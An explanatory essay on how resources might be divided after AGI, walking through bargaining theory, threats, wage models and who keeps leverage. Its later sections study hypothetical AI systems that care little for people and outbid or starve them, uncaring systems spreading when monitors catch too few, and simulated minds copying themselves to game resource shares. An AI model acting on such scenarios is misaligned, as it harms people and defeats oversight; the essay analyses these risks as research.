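# Dividing resources after AGI: equal shares or bargaining power

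## What would be divided, and the two ways of dividing it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the work people do, including physical work once robots are good enough. If such machines become cheap, most people will no longer be able to live by selling their time. The economy will also gain access to far more energy and material than it uses today, much of it in places where ownership is unsettled. People will then have to decide who owns the machines, who receives what they produce and who may take the unclaimed resources, or leave the outcome to circumstance.

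Proposals for dividing resources after AGI fall into two groups. The first gives every person an equal claim, or at least requires that nobody end up worse off than under some fair starting point. The second divides resources according to the wealth, control and force each party already has. The two can be combined, for example by guaranteeing everyone an equal minimum and dividing the rest by bargaining power, but they rest on different ideas of what entitles a person to a share.

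### What AGI would change

An employer pays a wage because the work is worth at least that much and nothing cheaper will do it. Once a machine does the same job for the price of its electricity and upkeep, that price caps what anyone will pay a person. The money once paid as wages goes instead to the owners of the machines and of the resources the machines need, such as energy, land and minerals.

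This does not require mass unemployment. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, point out that even if many well-paid jobs survive, capital's share of income may rise greatly, and inequality with it. In the United States, labour's share is already at a historic low. Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which puts the country on track for its first year below half since records began in 1929 (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026). The share fell because profits grew faster than wages, which does not necessarily mean that pay fell, and the figure does not isolate AI's part in the change.

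In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman, a longtime researcher on the economics of advanced AI, estimates how much energy there might be to divide. Humanity now uses around 10¹³ watts, or thousands of watts per person. Sunlight strikes the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and capturing 5 or 10% of that would provide about a million watts for each person alive. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a human body on 100. If engineers can match the efficiency of biology, one person's share would power either 50,000 brains' worth of AI or 10,000 human-sized robots.

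Shulman then values this labor at $100 an hour. At that rate, a worker who never sleeps would make $876,000 a year, and 50,000 of them would make about $44 billion, which Shulman rounds up to more than $50 billion for every human being. This figure is better read as a quantity of work, not as anyone's future income, because skilled work pays $100 an hour today due to its scarcity, and in this world it would be abundant.

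The tightest limit on Earth is heat, because an economy that gives off more than the planet can radiate away would make it too hot to live on. That creates pressure to move industry into space. On Shulman's figures, the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy and room to shed heat. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie around other stars, according to *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. These are all physical limits. Whether an economy would approach them, and how fast, is a separate dispute.

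### Income, capital and unclaimed resources

People who talk about "sharing the gains from AI" may have any of three different things in mind, and it matters which.

Income is a flow, such as a monthly payment, a tax refund or a pension. Its weakness is that it stops if the payer stops paying.

Productive capital consists of the things that generate the income, such as chips, robots, power plants, or shares in the companies that run them. Its owners receive income too, but they may also have a say in what the capital does. Trammell and Ho base their comparison of payment schemes on this difference, because a population can receive a generous income from machines it has almost no control over.

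Claims on resources that nobody yet owns differ in that no present holder has to give anything up. The solar system is the obvious example. *Splitting the Sun Equally*, a speculative sketch posted online, gives each person one nine-billionth of the Sun's energy output. Anyone may run solar panels up to that allowance, and whoever collects more has to rent the excess from other people. By Shulman's figures, each share would be thousands of times the energy that all of humanity uses now. Earth has unclaimed resources too. If waste heat limits industry there, permission to emit heat becomes valuable, and Shulman suggests that states might receive heat quotas based on their population, their past economic contribution or both.

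Equality in one of these does not bring equality in the others. Ten people could own every robot in a country where everyone draws the same income. Giving everyone an equal share of the Sun's energy would not settle who owns the solar panels. But over time one kind of holding turns into another, which is why the unclaimed resources are so contentious. Forethought worries that a single country or company with a temporary technical lead could use it to grab resources in the solar system, which could supply up to a billion times the energy of the sunlight that falls on Earth. That country or company could then outgrow everyone else without using force.

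Existing law would not obviously stop this. The Space Review, an online publication on space policy, reports that there is no universal consensus on how to interpret the Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on the subject. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have their own laws on space mining. Forethought thinks it reasonably likely that the rule in practice will be "seizers keepers", meaning that whoever gets to a resource first keeps it indefinitely.

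### Two people and 100 units

The terms used to describe division are easier to learn from a small example. Ana owns some machines, and Ben owns a sunny field where the machines would run well. Together they can produce 100 units a year. If they cannot agree, Ana will produce 30 units by running the machines on a poorer site, and Ben will produce 10 by grazing sheep.

The *disagreement point* is what each party would get without an agreement, here 30 for Ana and 10 for Ben. The *surplus* is what an agreement yields beyond the sum of those amounts, here 100 minus 40, or 60. An *equal share* gives every living person a claim of the same size on whatever is being divided, so Ana and Ben would take 50 each. In *power-weighted bargaining*, each party's share depends on what it can do for or to the others. A crude version gives each party what it would get without an agreement plus half the surplus,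 so Ana would take 60 and Ben 40. Bargaining theory has more careful formulas.

Ben gets as much as 40 because Ana needs his field. This is *leverage*, the ability to withhold something the other party needs or to impose a cost on it. If Ana finds a second field, nearly as good, where the machines would yield 85 without Ben, the surplus shrinks to 5, and the same rule gives Ana 87.5 and Ben 12.5. Ben's field is as good as before, but Ana now has a substitute for it. AGI does roughly the same to people who sell labour, by providing a substitute for their work. Ana can also gain leverage by making a threat. If there is only Ben's field, but Ana could divert the stream that waters his sheep, Ben would get nothing without a deal. The surplus is then 70, and the rule gives Ana 65 and Ben 35. Ana gets 5 more than she would without the threat, even though she never has to carry it out.

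A *baseline* is the situation against which we measure a party's gain or loss, and it need not be the disagreement point. Suppose that last year, before the machines, Ana made 25 units and Ben made 20, 10 of them in wages from Ana. The machines ended those wages, so Ben's fallback is now 10, but he may well think that 20 is the fair baseline.

| Ana / Ben | How they might get there | Ben, against no deal | Ben, against last year |
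|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | Equal shares | +40 | +30 |
| 60 / 40 | Fallback plus half the surplus | +30 | +20 |
| 87.5 / 12.5 | The same rule, once Ana has a second field | +2.5 | −7.5 |
| 89 / 11 | Ana, with one field, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer | +1 | −9 |

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off than a stated baseline. Every row leaves Ben better off than he would be with no deal, even the last, where Ana gets 59 of the 60 units of surplus. If the baseline is last year instead, the bottom two rows are not Pareto improvements. So "everyone gains" rules out very little without a stated baseline.

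The test can also rule out equal shares. With the second field to fall back on, Ana makes 85 alone, and an even split would leave Ana 35 units worse off. Equal shares are then no longer a Pareto improvement over no deal, so Ana will not agree to them voluntarily. As one party becomes stronger, the range of divisions it would willingly accept narrows.

If the total is large enough, even the smallest share is large in absolute terms. Shulman expects no general poverty after AGI for roughly this reason. Governments already redistribute a sizeable fraction of what their territories produce, and if output rose a hundredfold or a thousandfold while that fraction stayed the same, people would on average be hundreds of times richer than today. Shulman's expectation depends on citizens keeping some political influence, or on those in charge remaining willing to spend a modest portion of output on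 them. The Astral Codex Ten essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes such a future, in which the poor may live like kings while a small number of immortal trillionaires permanently control most of the reachable universe.

Whether that matters depends partly on what resources buy. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a July 2026 post, objects to a scenario in which everyone is rich by present standards but some people end up buying other people's galaxies. The post concedes that luxuries quickly lose their appeal, so a gap of 1,000 galaxies to one would hardly matter if resources bought only things like mansions. But usable energy also buys years of life and computing power for one's own mind, and the post argues that the benefits of these don't level off. On this view, someone with a thousandth of the resources would die roughly a thousand times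 sooner. Nobody can check this claim about very distant technology now, but if it is right, being rich by today's standards is the wrong test of whether the inequality matters.

### Who the parties are

Columbus returned from the Americas in March 1493, and within fifteen months Spain and Portugal had negotiated a treaty dividing the new lands between them. *Carving up the future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites this to warn how quickly powerful parties can divide something they barely understand. The two crowns agreed to leave alone any territory with a Christian ruler. The people who lived in the Americas took no part in the negotiations. The essay expects the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies to attend a comparable convention on AI.

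AI companies come first because they run the systems. How much power this gives them depends on how fast AI progresses. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme case, which it labels speculative, where the first project to build AGI gets so far ahead that it determines what happens next for the world and shares power only if it chooses to. Shareholders are a separate party because they have a legal claim on a company's profits but do not operate its machines. They depend on courts and police to enforce that claim.

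Governments can tax, regulate and use force. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan do not lead in building AI, but they could withhold parts of the chip supply chain that AI developers cannot quickly replace. Including governments also makes "equal" ambiguous, because shares could be equal per state or per person. If every state received the same share of the solar system, a resident of Luxembourg would have about 2,000 times as much as a resident of India.

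The general public, which is nearly everyone, has had its work, votes and spending to bargain with. AGI removes most of the value of its work.

The AI systems themselves might be property or owners. Forethought describes a range of arrangements, from people owning digital minds as they own software today to digital minds owning themselves, selling their labour, holding property and voting. If they could vote, they would soon have nearly all the votes, because software copies itself much faster than people have children. Copying is also a problem for equal shares. *Splitting the Sun Equally* raises the case of a simulated person who runs a million copies of itself, manipulates the market in the now smaller slices, and then archives all the copies but one. Counting only living human beings would prevent this, but it would exclude future generations and any digital minds that do deserve a share.

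### What a divider has to settle

Making or judging a division starts with forecasting what split bargaining power would produce if nobody interfered, and who would still have leverage once machines do the work. The next step is to choose a baseline, because Ben's 12.5 units are a gain from one starting point and a loss from another. Both steps are needed before weighing the case for giving everyone an equal claim against the case for following existing wealth and power.

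Even if the case for equal shares is the better one, the strong still have to accept it, so what terms would they agree to? Should people receive cash, capital or claims on space? If people can trade freely, would their shares stay equal, and if not, should the law forbid them to sell? The division would also have to be kept in place. That may require an enforcer, a body or system that makes the parties keep to the terms and has enough power to overwhelm all of them together, or a balance of power among the parties might be enough.

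## Calculating the split that bargaining power would produce

Ana received 60 units and Ben 40 under a rule that gives each party its fallback plus half the surplus. That rule is a special case of a theory economists have worked on since 1950. Forecasting a division with the theory requires knowing what the parties can produce together, what each would get without a deal, and how strong each is in the talks.

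In a simple example, a company runs the AI systems, and the public bargains through its government, which controls the land, the power grid and the permits. If they agree, they will produce 100 units a year. If they don't, the company will make 40 at sites abroad and the public will make 10 with older technology. The surplus from agreeing is therefore 50 units a year.

### Nash's rule

The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), asked what two rational people should expect to get out of a bargain. Nash did not model the haggling. The paper instead sets out conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet and proves that only one rule meets them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, lists four:

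- Pareto optimality: no other available deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both sides get the same.
- Scale invariance: the deal doesn't depend on the numbers we happen to use to measure each party's satisfaction.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose a certain deal, and some other deals then become impossible, they still choose it.

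The only rule that satisfies all four is Nash's, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If the company gets *x* and the public gets *y*, where *x* and *y* add up to 100, the rule maximises (*x* − 40)(*y* − 10). The product is largest when the company gets 65 and the public gets 35, which gives 25 × 25 = 625. Moving ten units from the public to the company lowers the product to 35 × 15 = 525, and an even split of the total lowers it to 10 × 40 = 400.

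The first two conditions are enough to produce this result if payoffs are linear, meaning that a party values its last unit as much as its first. Because the parties can then divide the 50 units of gain in any proportion and the situation looks the same from both sides, each gets 25 of those units.

The other two conditions are needed for less regular cases. Nash's proof rescales each party's satisfaction so that the deal with the largest product counts as a gain of 1 for each. The gains from any possible deal then add up to at most 2, so all possible deals fit inside a larger, symmetrical set. In that larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality select the deal that gives 1 to each party. Removing the impossible deals eliminates only alternatives that the parties would not have chosen, so the choice stays the same.

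Payoffs may well not be linear for a public that has lost most of its wages. Suppose its satisfaction rises only with the square root of its gain, so the first few units matter far more than later ones. Nash's rule then gives the company 73.3 and the public 26.7. Kıbrıs describes this as a general feature of the rule, which gives a party more when its opponent is more averse to risk. People who badly need the first few units will give up a lot to avoid having no deal. The public's need therefore reduces its share in this model, although many would consider that need a reason to give it more.

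### A rival rule

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replace Nash's fourth condition. Suppose the country's constitution prevents the public from taking more than 40 of the 100 units. Nash's split still gives the public 35, since the cap allows it. But the cap rules out the deals that would have been best for the public, and one might expect that to weaken its position.

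Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have made. Without the cap, that gain is 50 for each party, and the split is again 65 and 35. With the cap, the public's largest possible gain falls to 30. Each party then gets 62.5% of its largest possible gain, which leaves the company with 71.25 units and the public with 28.75.

Nash's rule has better support for forecasting. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), a report on cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, finds that models of the bargaining process lead to Nash's rule more often than to the other rule. The choice matters less if the parties can compensate each other in something that both value linearly, such as money. The online essay *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that the two rules give the same answer when each party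 has enough of this good to compensate the other for any change in the deal.

### Unequal power

Nash meant symmetry to express equal bargaining skill. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, drops that condition and keeps the rest. What remains is a family of rules in which each party's gain has an exponent, or weight, that stands for its power. If the company's weight is *p*, the parties choose the deal that maximises

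(*x* − 40)^*p* × (*y* − 10)^(1 − *p*).

With linear payoffs, *p* is the company's share of the surplus. A weight of 0.9 gives it 45 of the 50 units, for a final split of 85 and 15. Kalai also shows that bargaining with unequal weights is equivalent to bargaining with equal weights among copies of the parties, so a weight of 0.9 has the same effect as nine copies of the company negotiating with one copy of the public.

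Some bargaining weight will fit almost any outcome. An analyst who sees a split of 85 and 15 can always say afterwards that the company's power was 0.9. To forecast a split, the analyst has to get the weight from something other than the outcome, and the best-known candidate is patience.

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, has two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. After each proposal, the other player accepts it or makes a counteroffer in the next round. Waiting is costly, so each player will accept an offer as good as what it could get by refusing, minus the cost of the delay. The proposer knows this and offers exactly that much. Only one division is consistent with both players reasoning this way, and they agree to it in the first round. If a unit that arrives one round late keeps a fraction *d*₁ of its value for the first proposer and *d*₂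 for the other player, the first proposer's share is

(1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

Suppose the company and the public live on their 40 and 10 units while they negotiate over the other 50. The company proposes first and loses 1% of value with each round of delay, while the public loses 9%. The company's share is then 0.09 / 0.0991, or about 0.91, which is close to the weight of 0.9. The company gets this much because it loses less by waiting, even if it is no better at arguing. A public whose wages have stopped may need an agreement quickly, but savings or an existing public income would make that need less urgent.

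Rubinstein also considers players who lose a fixed amount each round. The split is then more lopsided, because a first proposer who loses even slightly less per round than the other player takes the whole pie.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects these games to Nash's rule. It covers one game in which players dislike delay and another in which talks may break down at any moment. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, the split in both games approaches Nash's, provided the analyst picks the right disagreement point.

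That condition can change the forecast a lot. What a party receives while talks continue differs from what it would get by walking away for good. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) compares two predictions. In the conventional one, the walk-away payoff is the disagreement point. In the other, which is based on the players' best strategies, this payoff has no effect unless the party would actually leave. The second prediction performed well in the experiment.

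Suppose neither side earns anything during the talks, and the company can earn its 40 units, and the public its 10, only by ending the talks permanently. Equally patient parties would then take 50 each. The company would not give up 50 units to earn 40, so its sites abroad would not increase its share. If it could earn 60 abroad, the public would have to offer 60 to keep it, but no more. The forecast of 65 and 35 therefore assumes that the company can earn its 40 units during the dispute.

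### Threats

Nash's 1950 paper assumes that neither party can affect the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) removes that assumption. In its model, each party first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree. These threats set the disagreement point, from which the parties then bargain.

Suppose the company could shut off services that the public's older technology depends on. The public's fallback would drop from 10 to 0, and the company's would drop from 40 to 35 because of lost sales. The surplus would grow to 65, and each side would get half of it on top of its fallback, leaving the company with 67.5 and the public with 32.5. Carrying out the threat would hurt the company, but like Ana, it never has to. It gains 2.5 units just by making the threat.

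With equal power and linear payoffs, the company's final amount is half of (100 + its own fallback − the public's fallback). A threat therefore increases the threatener's final amount whenever carrying it out would lower the target's fallback more than the threatener's. Suppose the public could also make a threat, to block the company's imports, which would lower the company's fallback by 20 and its own by 5. If both sides make their threats, the fallbacks become 15 for the company and −5 for the public, which would have to live off its savings. The table shows the resulting splits, with the company's amount first, and also covers unequal weights.

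| Threats made | Equal power | Company's weight is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 / 35 | 85 / 15 |
| Company's only | 67.5 / 32.5 | 93.5 / 6.5 |
| Public's only | 57.5 / 42.5 | 87.5 / 12.5 |
| Both | 60 / 40 | 96 / 4 |

With equal bargaining power, the public gains from its threat. If the public's weight is only 0.1, the same threat leaves it worse off, because a threat now helps the public only if it would hurt the company more than nine times as much as the public. The company can gain from a threat even if it would hurt the company almost nine times as much as the public. Unequal bargaining power therefore also shifts the benefit of making threats toward the stronger side.

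In three of the table's eight cells, the public gets at most 12.5 units, and in two of those it accepts less than the 10 units it would have had if the two sides had gone their own way. Treutlein shows that bargaining from threats can, in general, leave a party worse off in this way. Whether a fair baseline should account for threats at all is a separate, moral question.

All of this depends on the company being able to commit to its threat. If talks failed, it would rather keep its 40 units than spend 5 of them hurting the public, and a public that knew this could ignore the threat. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find this problem much less serious when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. A company and a government that expect to share a country for decades are closer to that case than to Nash's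 single encounter.

### Where the forecast can fail

Nash assumes each side knows the other's preferences, but people can lie about them. The public gets 26.7 units because it needs the first few so badly. It would get 35 if it could convince the company that it valued every unit equally. Kıbrıs reports that, under Nash's rule, each party does best by understating how quickly its satisfaction levels off. When two parties divide a single good and both do this, they end up with equal shares. A party can also exaggerate how good its fallback is, which is harder to disprove if nobody has tested it.

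The forecast also depends on the number of parties. If the public were two groups that could each block the deal, three parties would split the surplus equally, and the two groups would together get 43.3 units instead of 35. With 99 such groups, the company would keep half a unit of the surplus. But most people can't block anything by themselves, and a company can make a deal with some groups and leave out the rest. Treutlein finds that Nash's split among many parties may not hold, because some of them could do better by making a separate deal. The analyst has to work out who can stop a deal, and even counting the parties is difficult when they include AI systems that can be copied at will.

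Talks can also drag on or collapse. In Rubinstein's game the players settle at once, but *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* describes a related game in which the players' own actions affect what happens during a dispute. In that game, even fully rational players with perfect information may delay agreement. In the company's case, each year of delay wastes 50 units.

Real people also care about fairness. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* studied players with unequal patience and found that rationality, learning and fairness all affected the outcome. The model could fit the size of the players' deviations only by allowing for a bias toward refusing inequitable offers. A company that used a formula to set its offer to the public at 15 units might therefore fail to reach an agreement.

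### Accepting unfair offers only some of the time

When two sides honestly disagree about what is fair, refusing every offer that seems unfair can prevent a deal that would benefit both. But accepting every offer that beats the fallback encourages the other side to offer as little as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI, proposed a compromise in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. A party may accept a deal it considers unfair, but only if the other side also gets less than it would under the deal the first party considers fair.

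Suppose the public thinks a fair split gives the company 65 and the public 35, while the company thinks it should get 75 and the public 25. They could settle on 65 for the company and 25 for the public, or slightly less for each. Neither gains from a self-serving idea of fairness, and they waste only 10 units instead of the whole surplus. A later post, *Cooperative Oracles*, generalises the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

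Wasting units on purpose is awkward, so another version uses chance. The public announces that it will accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the company gains less on average than it would from proposing the fair split. The company would gain 25 from the fair split and 45 from a split of 85 and 15, so the public accepts the latter with a probability slightly below 25/45, say 55%. The company's average gain is then 24.75. If it proposed 70 and 30, it would gain 30, and the public could accept about 83% of the time. Small disagreements therefore rarely destroy a deal, but the risk rises as the company asks for more.

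The method can work even if the company doesn't share the public's idea of fairness and isn't open to argument. A company committed to demanding 85 whatever happens still averages less than 65. But the public has to know roughly what the deal is worth to the company, and the company has to believe the public's threat to refuse. An elected government would find it hard to make that threat credible, because it would sometimes have to turn down 15 units, leave its citizens with 10, and explain that a random draw had decided it.

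The method also gives the public no new leverage, because when the public refuses, the company loses only what it would have gained over its fallback. Suppose the company could make 95 units without the public, and the public's fallback had fallen from 10 units to nothing. Equal power would then give the public only 2.5 units, and refusing at random could protect no more than that.

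## Checking who would still have leverage

In the last example, the public could protect only 2.5 units because the company barely needed the public. To forecast how resources would be divided after AGI, we therefore need to find out what the stronger party would lose if ordinary people stopped cooperating, and what they could do to it if talks failed.

Mohseni (2026) models this question in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. "Mutualism" is a biological term for a relationship that benefits both partners, in this case humanity and AI systems. People count as benefiting only if they do better than they did before AI. Mohseni treats AI systems as if they pursued goals, without claiming anything about their inner lives. If AI stays a tool, the model instead describes a bargain between the people who control it and the rest of the public, and the controllers' concern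 for everyone else replaces the AI's concern for people.

### When exchange is enough

The two parties divide one unit of resources. The result depends mainly on these quantities:

- Independence (θ): the fraction of its full productivity that the AI keeps without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. At 0 it can do nothing alone, and at 1 it doesn't need people at all.
- The sustaining share: the resources people must receive to keep that labour and infrastructure going.
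- The cost of conflict: for people, the fraction of their pre-AI payoff they lose if bargaining fails (δ), and for the AI, the fraction of its full output it loses (γ).
- Care, or alignment (α): the weight the AI gives to people's payoff, as against its own goal.
- Bargaining power (*p*): the AI's weight in Nash's rule, as in Kalai's version.
- Capability (κ): how much of its goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources.

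An AI that doesn't care about people and can't be harmed by them would give up resources only in exchange for what they add to its output. People add a fraction 1 − θ of its full output, so it would never give them more than that fraction. Exchange can therefore keep people above their pre-AI standard of living only if 1 − θ is larger than both the sustaining share and the share that restores that standard.

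Suppose AI makes resources in human hands 10 times as productive. People could then live as well on a tenth of the resources as they did before on all of them. If that tenth is the sustaining share, exchange can protect people only while the AI's independence is below 0.9. At 0.8, the AI makes 80 units alone and 100 with human help, so it gains from the exchange as long as it gives people less than 20, and they need 10. At 0.95, it gains only if it gives them less than 5. The AI's capability doesn't change the 0.9 limit, because a more capable AI makes proportionally more both with human help and without it.

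Below the threshold, a good deal is possible, but people may not get it. Suppose independence is 0.8, the sustaining share is 5%, and people would lose half their old payoff if talks failed. In Mohseni's formula, their payoff from a share *x* is 1 − e^(−10*x*), which rises steeply and then levels off. With equal bargaining power, Nash's rule gives them about 10.5% of the resources and leaves them roughly 3% better off than before AI. If the AI's bargaining weight is 0.9, they get about 5.3%, and their payoff falls to 65% of what it was. They still accept, since refusing would leave them with 50% of their old payoff. In Mohseni's 16,384 parameter combinations, the condition for a good deal held in 62.3%, while exchange kept people above their old level in 36.8%. These figures depend on the ranges chosen and are not probabilities.

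People can also have leverage through the damage they could do. A deal that restores their old level is possible only if 1 − θ and γ together exceed the share they need. Suppose they could destroy 20 units of output. If a fully independent AI makes 100 units, γ is 0.2, which is enough to secure a tenth of the resources. If it makes 1,000 units, γ falls to 0.02, which is too little. This leverage therefore lasts only if people's ability to do damage grows along with the AI's output.

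Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AIs become more independent of people as they become more capable, and that human threats lose their force. One objection is that an AI that doesn't need people might leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that people would then lose nothing, but points out that an AI can harm them without violence by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

### How much care people would need from the AI

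Once the AI is fully independent and people can't hurt it, only its care for them can keep them above their old level. If it also has all the bargaining power, the weight it must give to their payoff is

α = κ / (κ + *m*),

where *m* is how fast people's payoff rises with extra resources at the point where they have regained their old standard of living. With the tenfold productivity above, *m* is about 3.68. Mohseni also derives a minimum that applies under any bargaining rule.

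| AI's capability (κ) | Minimum care under any rule | Care needed if the AI has all the power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.613 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 0.941 | 0.965 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

The exact numbers depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, but the rise toward 1 doesn't. That rise requires the AI's goals to be insatiable, meaning that as the AI becomes more capable, extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to people. Otherwise, the required care stays bounded. In the parameter search, 41.9% of cases needed a weight between 0.9 and 0.9999 when the goal's value grew with capability, and none did when it didn't. Fast growth in what people can do with resources also limits the required care. For example, if human productivity always equals κ, the last column stays at 0.731.

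So the pessimistic result depends heavily on whether goals are satiable. Where people control the AI, the goals that matter are theirs. Someone who wants only comfort could give away most of a vast fortune and hardly notice, but the loss might matter to someone who wants influence, or the extra years of life that energy will provide according to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*. The public may also want more than comfort. Mohseni finds that people who value being able to correct the AI need it to care about them somewhat even if its goals are satiable, because correction interferes with those goals.

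### Whether caring systems would survive

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so some variants spread and others disappear. Suppose caring systems leave people a tenth of the resources, uncaring ones leave nothing, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. Uncaring systems then have an advantage equal to a tenth of the resources, and they spread unless their expected penalties are at least that large. A penalty here is any loss, including lost customers.

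If monitors catch 30% of uncaring systems and take half the resources of each one they catch, the expected penalty is 15% and the uncaring systems die out. If the monitors catch only 15%, the expected penalty is 7.5% and uncaring systems take over. Using AI systems to monitor each other adds a tipping point, because every uncaring system is one fewer honest monitor. If the detection rate starts at 30%, uncaring systems die out when they hold less than a third of the population's resources, but take over when they hold more.

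The argument would also apply to human owners if those who give less away have more to reinvest. But it only works where an owner's growth depends on the resources they keep. A government that taxed every owner equally would remove the advantage of being stingy.

### Which people would keep leverage

Humanity doesn't bargain as one party. Mohseni shows that if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs the input. Any group that asks for more loses the sale to another that asks for slightly less. A group therefore has leverage only if it controls a chokepoint (an input the AI can't get elsewhere) or belongs to a coalition of suppliers that doesn't break up. Competition among AI systems for human partners can raise the human share, but no higher than 1 − θ.

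In a worked case, an elite of 5% of the population controls the chips and their supply chain. The elite stays above its old level without any care from the AI until independence reaches about 0.92. Everyone else needs a care weight of 0.81 to stay above their old level even when independence is only 0.5. This gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. Still, the case shows why an average can mislead, since humanity as a whole may gain from a bargain that leaves most people worse off. It also shows that proposals to keep AI under control by controlling chips preserve leverage for whoever controls the chips, rather than for people in general.

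### Wages after full automation

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy in which computing power, or compute, can do all valuable work. Growth can't continue without some kinds of work, such as producing energy and moving goods, and machines eventually do all of these. People may keep other work, such as hospitality or live performance. In either case, pay can't exceed the cost of having a machine do the work. That cost is above zero because compute that does a nurse's work can't do something else at the same time.

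Total output then becomes the sum of what compute produces and what people produce. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion people perform at most 8 × 10²⁷. If the economy's compute reaches 10³⁰ operations a second, labour's share of income falls below 1%. Some estimates of long-run compute go as high as 10⁵⁴. Because output is a sum, labour's share is also the fraction of output that would disappear if everyone went on strike. This fraction corresponds to Mohseni's 1 − θ.

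Wages need not fall. Restrepo imagines moving some workers to a zone without AGI, where they produce what they did before. If that output were worth more than their work in the AGI economy, an efficient economy would already have moved them. Total wages therefore can't drop below the old level, although some people's wages can. People could be better paid than today and still have almost no leverage.

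*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) is more pessimistic, finding that wages collapse once machines can do every task. Restrepo's comparison is with an economy that has no compute, whereas workers in Korinek and Suh's model start out earning more because they have capital to work with and labour is scarce relative to it. Full automation ends that scarcity. The argument from a separate zone also fails, as Restrepo acknowledges, if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for land, energy or minerals. Korinek and Suh likewise find that fixed resources make the outlook for wages worse.

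Wages can keep rising in their model if enough hard tasks always remain for people, or if society reserves enough jobs for them, such as priest and judge. Other papers give reasons why the economy might still need people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that labour can keep a positive share of income if physical tasks take too much compute to automate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real bottleneck is people's capacity to check AI systems' work. Both papers describe a world that hasn't reached AGI as defined here, or is at an early stage of it, but that stage might last long enough to matter.

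Comparative advantage is the one argument meant to hold even if machines are better at everything. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of a lawyer who could do her own taxes in half an hour but bills clients $1,000 an hour. Doing them herself would cost her $500 in billings, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI short of chips might hire people in the same way, because people don't run on chips. But Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy, which people also need, would do better to take it all and let them starve. Mohseni adds two conditions beyond being worth hiring: what people add has to be worth more than the share they need, and they must not undercut one another.

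### Whether states would still look after their citizens

A government could pass the gains on to people who have no leverage over AI themselves, but Trammell and Ho describe a common worry about relying on this. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, possibly because elites had come to need educated workers living close together in cities, who could organise strikes if elites denied them political representation. If machines do the work, elites lose that reason to share power.

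*Gradual disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) generalises the argument. As Mohseni summarises it, states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and automation ends that reliance. Drago and Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) also considers what happens to people powerful institutions no longer need. There is a precedent in countries with oil or other income of their own, since states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them.

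Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Essentially every developed country makes large transfers to people whose work the market values little, especially the elderly. Such transfers can sustain themselves because each taxpayer keeps paying to avoid punishment by a legal system that the other taxpayers fund.

That reply refutes the strong claim that governments support only the people they need, but it is weaker evidence about a world where they need almost nobody. Today's pensioners vote, and many have children who work and pay taxes, so a government that cut them off would anger people it depends on. No country has yet supported a whole population that it didn't need as workers, soldiers or taxpayers.

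### Who has leverage in 2026

For now, governments can do serious harm to AI companies. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, a leading developer, to block all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order applied inside and outside the country and included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Chen's *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company withdrew both models that day but objected to the process and said the directive didn't specify the security concerns.

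A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling its models' vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

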